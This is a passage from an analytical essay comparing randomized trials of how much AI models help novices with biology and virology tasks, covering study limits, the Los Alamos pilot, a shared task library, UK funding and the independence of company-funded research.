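A fourfold improvement can still leave people wrong most of the time. On a virology troubleshooting test that SecureBio developed, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, according to Hindustan Times. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts overall accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The ratio of those rounded figures is 3.4×, so the 4.16× improvement probably comes from a statistical model rather than simple division. The gain of about 12 percentage points gives a better idea of how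 much people learned to do.

Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On the troubleshooting test, recent models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices must have overruled correct answers, asked poor questions or asked none. With more practice, they might use the same models more effectively.

The study has other limits. Only ten people answered the written questions, so one able participant could affect many answers. Some participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online. The platform logged every use of its models, but it couldn't detect whether someone used a chatbot on their phone. On one of the long tasks, the researchers gave everyone the published paper behind the question, which helped the control group and reduced how much the models could add.

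Zhang and colleagues don't mention preregistration in their description of the experimental design. They kept data collectors from seeing most of the answers, or any results, until collection ended. No developer ran the study, but outsiders still can't repeat all of it because several of its benchmarks are private.

### The Los Alamos pilot

OpenAI announced a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory in July 2024 to test how its models could help people in a physical laboratory. The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, who prefer description to hypothesis tests, appears to have grown out of that partnership, though all four work at Los Alamos. They gave a harmless three-day task in basic biology to ten of the laboratory's employees who had no experience of this kind of work. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used OpenAI's o1 model.

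Three of the five people with the model finished the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the model would occur about 26% of the time. The pilot is therefore consistent with either a large uplift or none.

The control group's result after a second attempt is unclear. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one person succeeded the first time and one more the second time, which makes two, but they give the total as three of five. Four of the five people with the model succeeded within two attempts, so that group led by either one person or two. Readers can notice the discrepancy because the paper gives a count for each stage and not only the final percentages.

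An expert also helped participants who got stuck. This let the researchers observe every stage of the work, but it probably reduced the difference between the groups, since expert help can replace help from a model. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most volunteers could do most of it without AI. They don't mention preregistration in their methods, which matters less for a pilot that wasn't meant to be conclusive.

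### Different results from the same models

These studies seem to disagree with one another and with Anthropic, but they measured different things.

| Study | Participants | Task | Safeguards | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planning trial | 8 to 10 per group | Written plan, two days | Removed | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work, eight weeks | Classifiers off | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |
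| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and computing tasks, up to 13 hours | On | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory work, three days | Not stated | 3 of 5 succeeded with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Anthropic's protocol trial | PhD-level biologists | Written protocol, 16 hours | Removed | "Significantly better" protocols with Mythos Preview |

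The models' release dates can't explain why the first three results differ, because participants in all three studies could use Claude Opus 4 for at least part of the study. The kind of task probably matters most. A person can copy a model's answer into a plan or a test without understanding it, but in a laboratory they also have to carry it out, and one mistake can ruin a week's work. Anthropic's graders gave credit for partly correct plans, while Active Site's main outcome counted only completed work.

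Once readers allow for this, the laboratory and computer studies agree better than their headlines suggest. In both, 2025 models helped somewhat but were often wrong. Anthropic's 2.53× falls within the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, though Anthropic's figure is a ratio of marks and theirs is a ratio of success rates.

Safeguards seem to have made less difference than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues left them on, and 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. That could mean the safeguards were weak, or the questions weren't dangerous enough to trigger them.

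None of these independent studies tests Anthropic's current claim that its models fall short of CB-2, which concerns expert teams and novel weapons. A novice's failure at a basic technique doesn't show how much a model would help a specialist. In its post, METR calls for pilot studies with experts, but warns that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success in novel research is harder to define. Until an independent group runs such a study, outsiders have only the developers' own trials on the question that now matters most for Anthropic's safety case.

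### Building the capacity for more trials

METR's post proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several companies' models. Benchmarks would still cover each release, and the trials would show how far to trust the benchmarks. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap once the participants are in the laboratory. If the risk ever made constant evidence necessary, a permanent trial could keep recruiting new people and measure their performance as new models came out.

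The schedule depends on the company being able to correct a mistake after release. If a trial found dangerous uplift four months after a release, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers. It could not recall a model whose weights anyone could download, so the evidence for such a model has to be gathered before release.

According to the post, the main shortage is skilled staff, ahead of money. A team has to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit well over a hundred people and keep a laboratory running for weeks. If every group builds such a team from nothing and disbands it afterwards, each will make the same mistakes.

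A shared library of tasks could preserve some of what these teams learn by making each task's instructions, rubric and earlier control-group scores available to approved researchers. The control scores might be the most valuable part. Active Site expected 18.8% of its control group to succeed, but only 6.6% did. Los Alamos chose a task that was too easy, and Anthropic set a threshold for concern that was impossible to reach given its control group's score. Each team could have anticipated its problem if it had had earlier scores for the same task. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that finding a task both realistic and hard enough would take an "immense investment" in trying out candidates, which is a strong reason to do it once and share the result.

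A library would also make direct replication possible, because two groups could use the same task. But a leak would spoil the task for every group and might help an attacker. If every group borrowed the same few tasks, a flaw in those tasks would affect all their studies and could make their results agree even if they were wrong. Developers might also tune their models or safeguards to tasks they knew would be used. A library should therefore retire tasks regularly and keep some hidden from developers.

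Governments have begun to pay for trials. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomized trial on hacking. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had 157 participants, making it as large as Active Site's.

In October 2026 the British government also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit. According to the government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share is computing and model credits, access to their models and technical support, so it would not cover payments to participants or laboratory rent.

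The government's money could cover many trials. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, converts the government's contribution to $134 million. (The article prints euros for pounds.) Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $38 million over ten years, less than a third of that sum. But the announcement says the lab will first work on detecting biological threats early and speeding up vaccines and treatments, and it doesn't mention uplift studies. Reid also reports a further 120 million for the AI Security Institute, which has already commissioned one such trial and may be more likely than the lab to commission the next.

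### Company money and independence

Companies have helped fund or supply much of this independent work. Besides the Frontier Model Forum's grant, Active Site received help with design and operations from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Some of this help improves a study. For example, a group that wants to test a model without its safety classifiers probably has to ask the developer to switch them off.

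Companies that pool their money still share an interest in trials showing little uplift, because that would make strict regulation easier to resist. Active Site limited its funders' influence by consulting them on the design without giving them authority over it. The preregistration, the blinded assessment and the published code also make it hard to see how a funder could have changed the result.

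Funders had more of a say over publication. An advisory board assessed the ethical risks of publishing the trial and authorized its release. Two of its ten members represented funders, one from the Forum and one from Sentinel Bio. The board may have considered only information hazards, and two members can't outvote eight. But AI companies would welcome this result, so we can't tell from its release what the board would have done with an alarming one. Active Site could remove the doubt next time by promising in advance to publish the main result whatever it is, and leaving decisions about hazardous details to members with no tie to a funder.

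The later release of the transcripts to SecureBio and RAND is better evidence of independence. They used this material, which the public can't see, to publish a less comforting interpretation than the original.

Credits and access make a lab dependent in a different way from cash. The British lab can spend OpenAI's credits only on OpenAI's models, so the companies that support it will be the cheapest to study, and it may neglect the others. A company can also let an arrangement lapse after an embarrassing result. The lab would be more independent if its agreements guaranteed access for a fixed number of years and gave the companies no control over what it publishes.

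People move between these organisations too. Zhang, the first author of the Scale AI study, has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The study reported large uplift from models including OpenAI's, so there is little reason to think the prospect of a job softened its findings. But few people know how to run these trials, and AI developers are among their most likely employers. A government institute that offered long-term posts would give them somewhere else to work.
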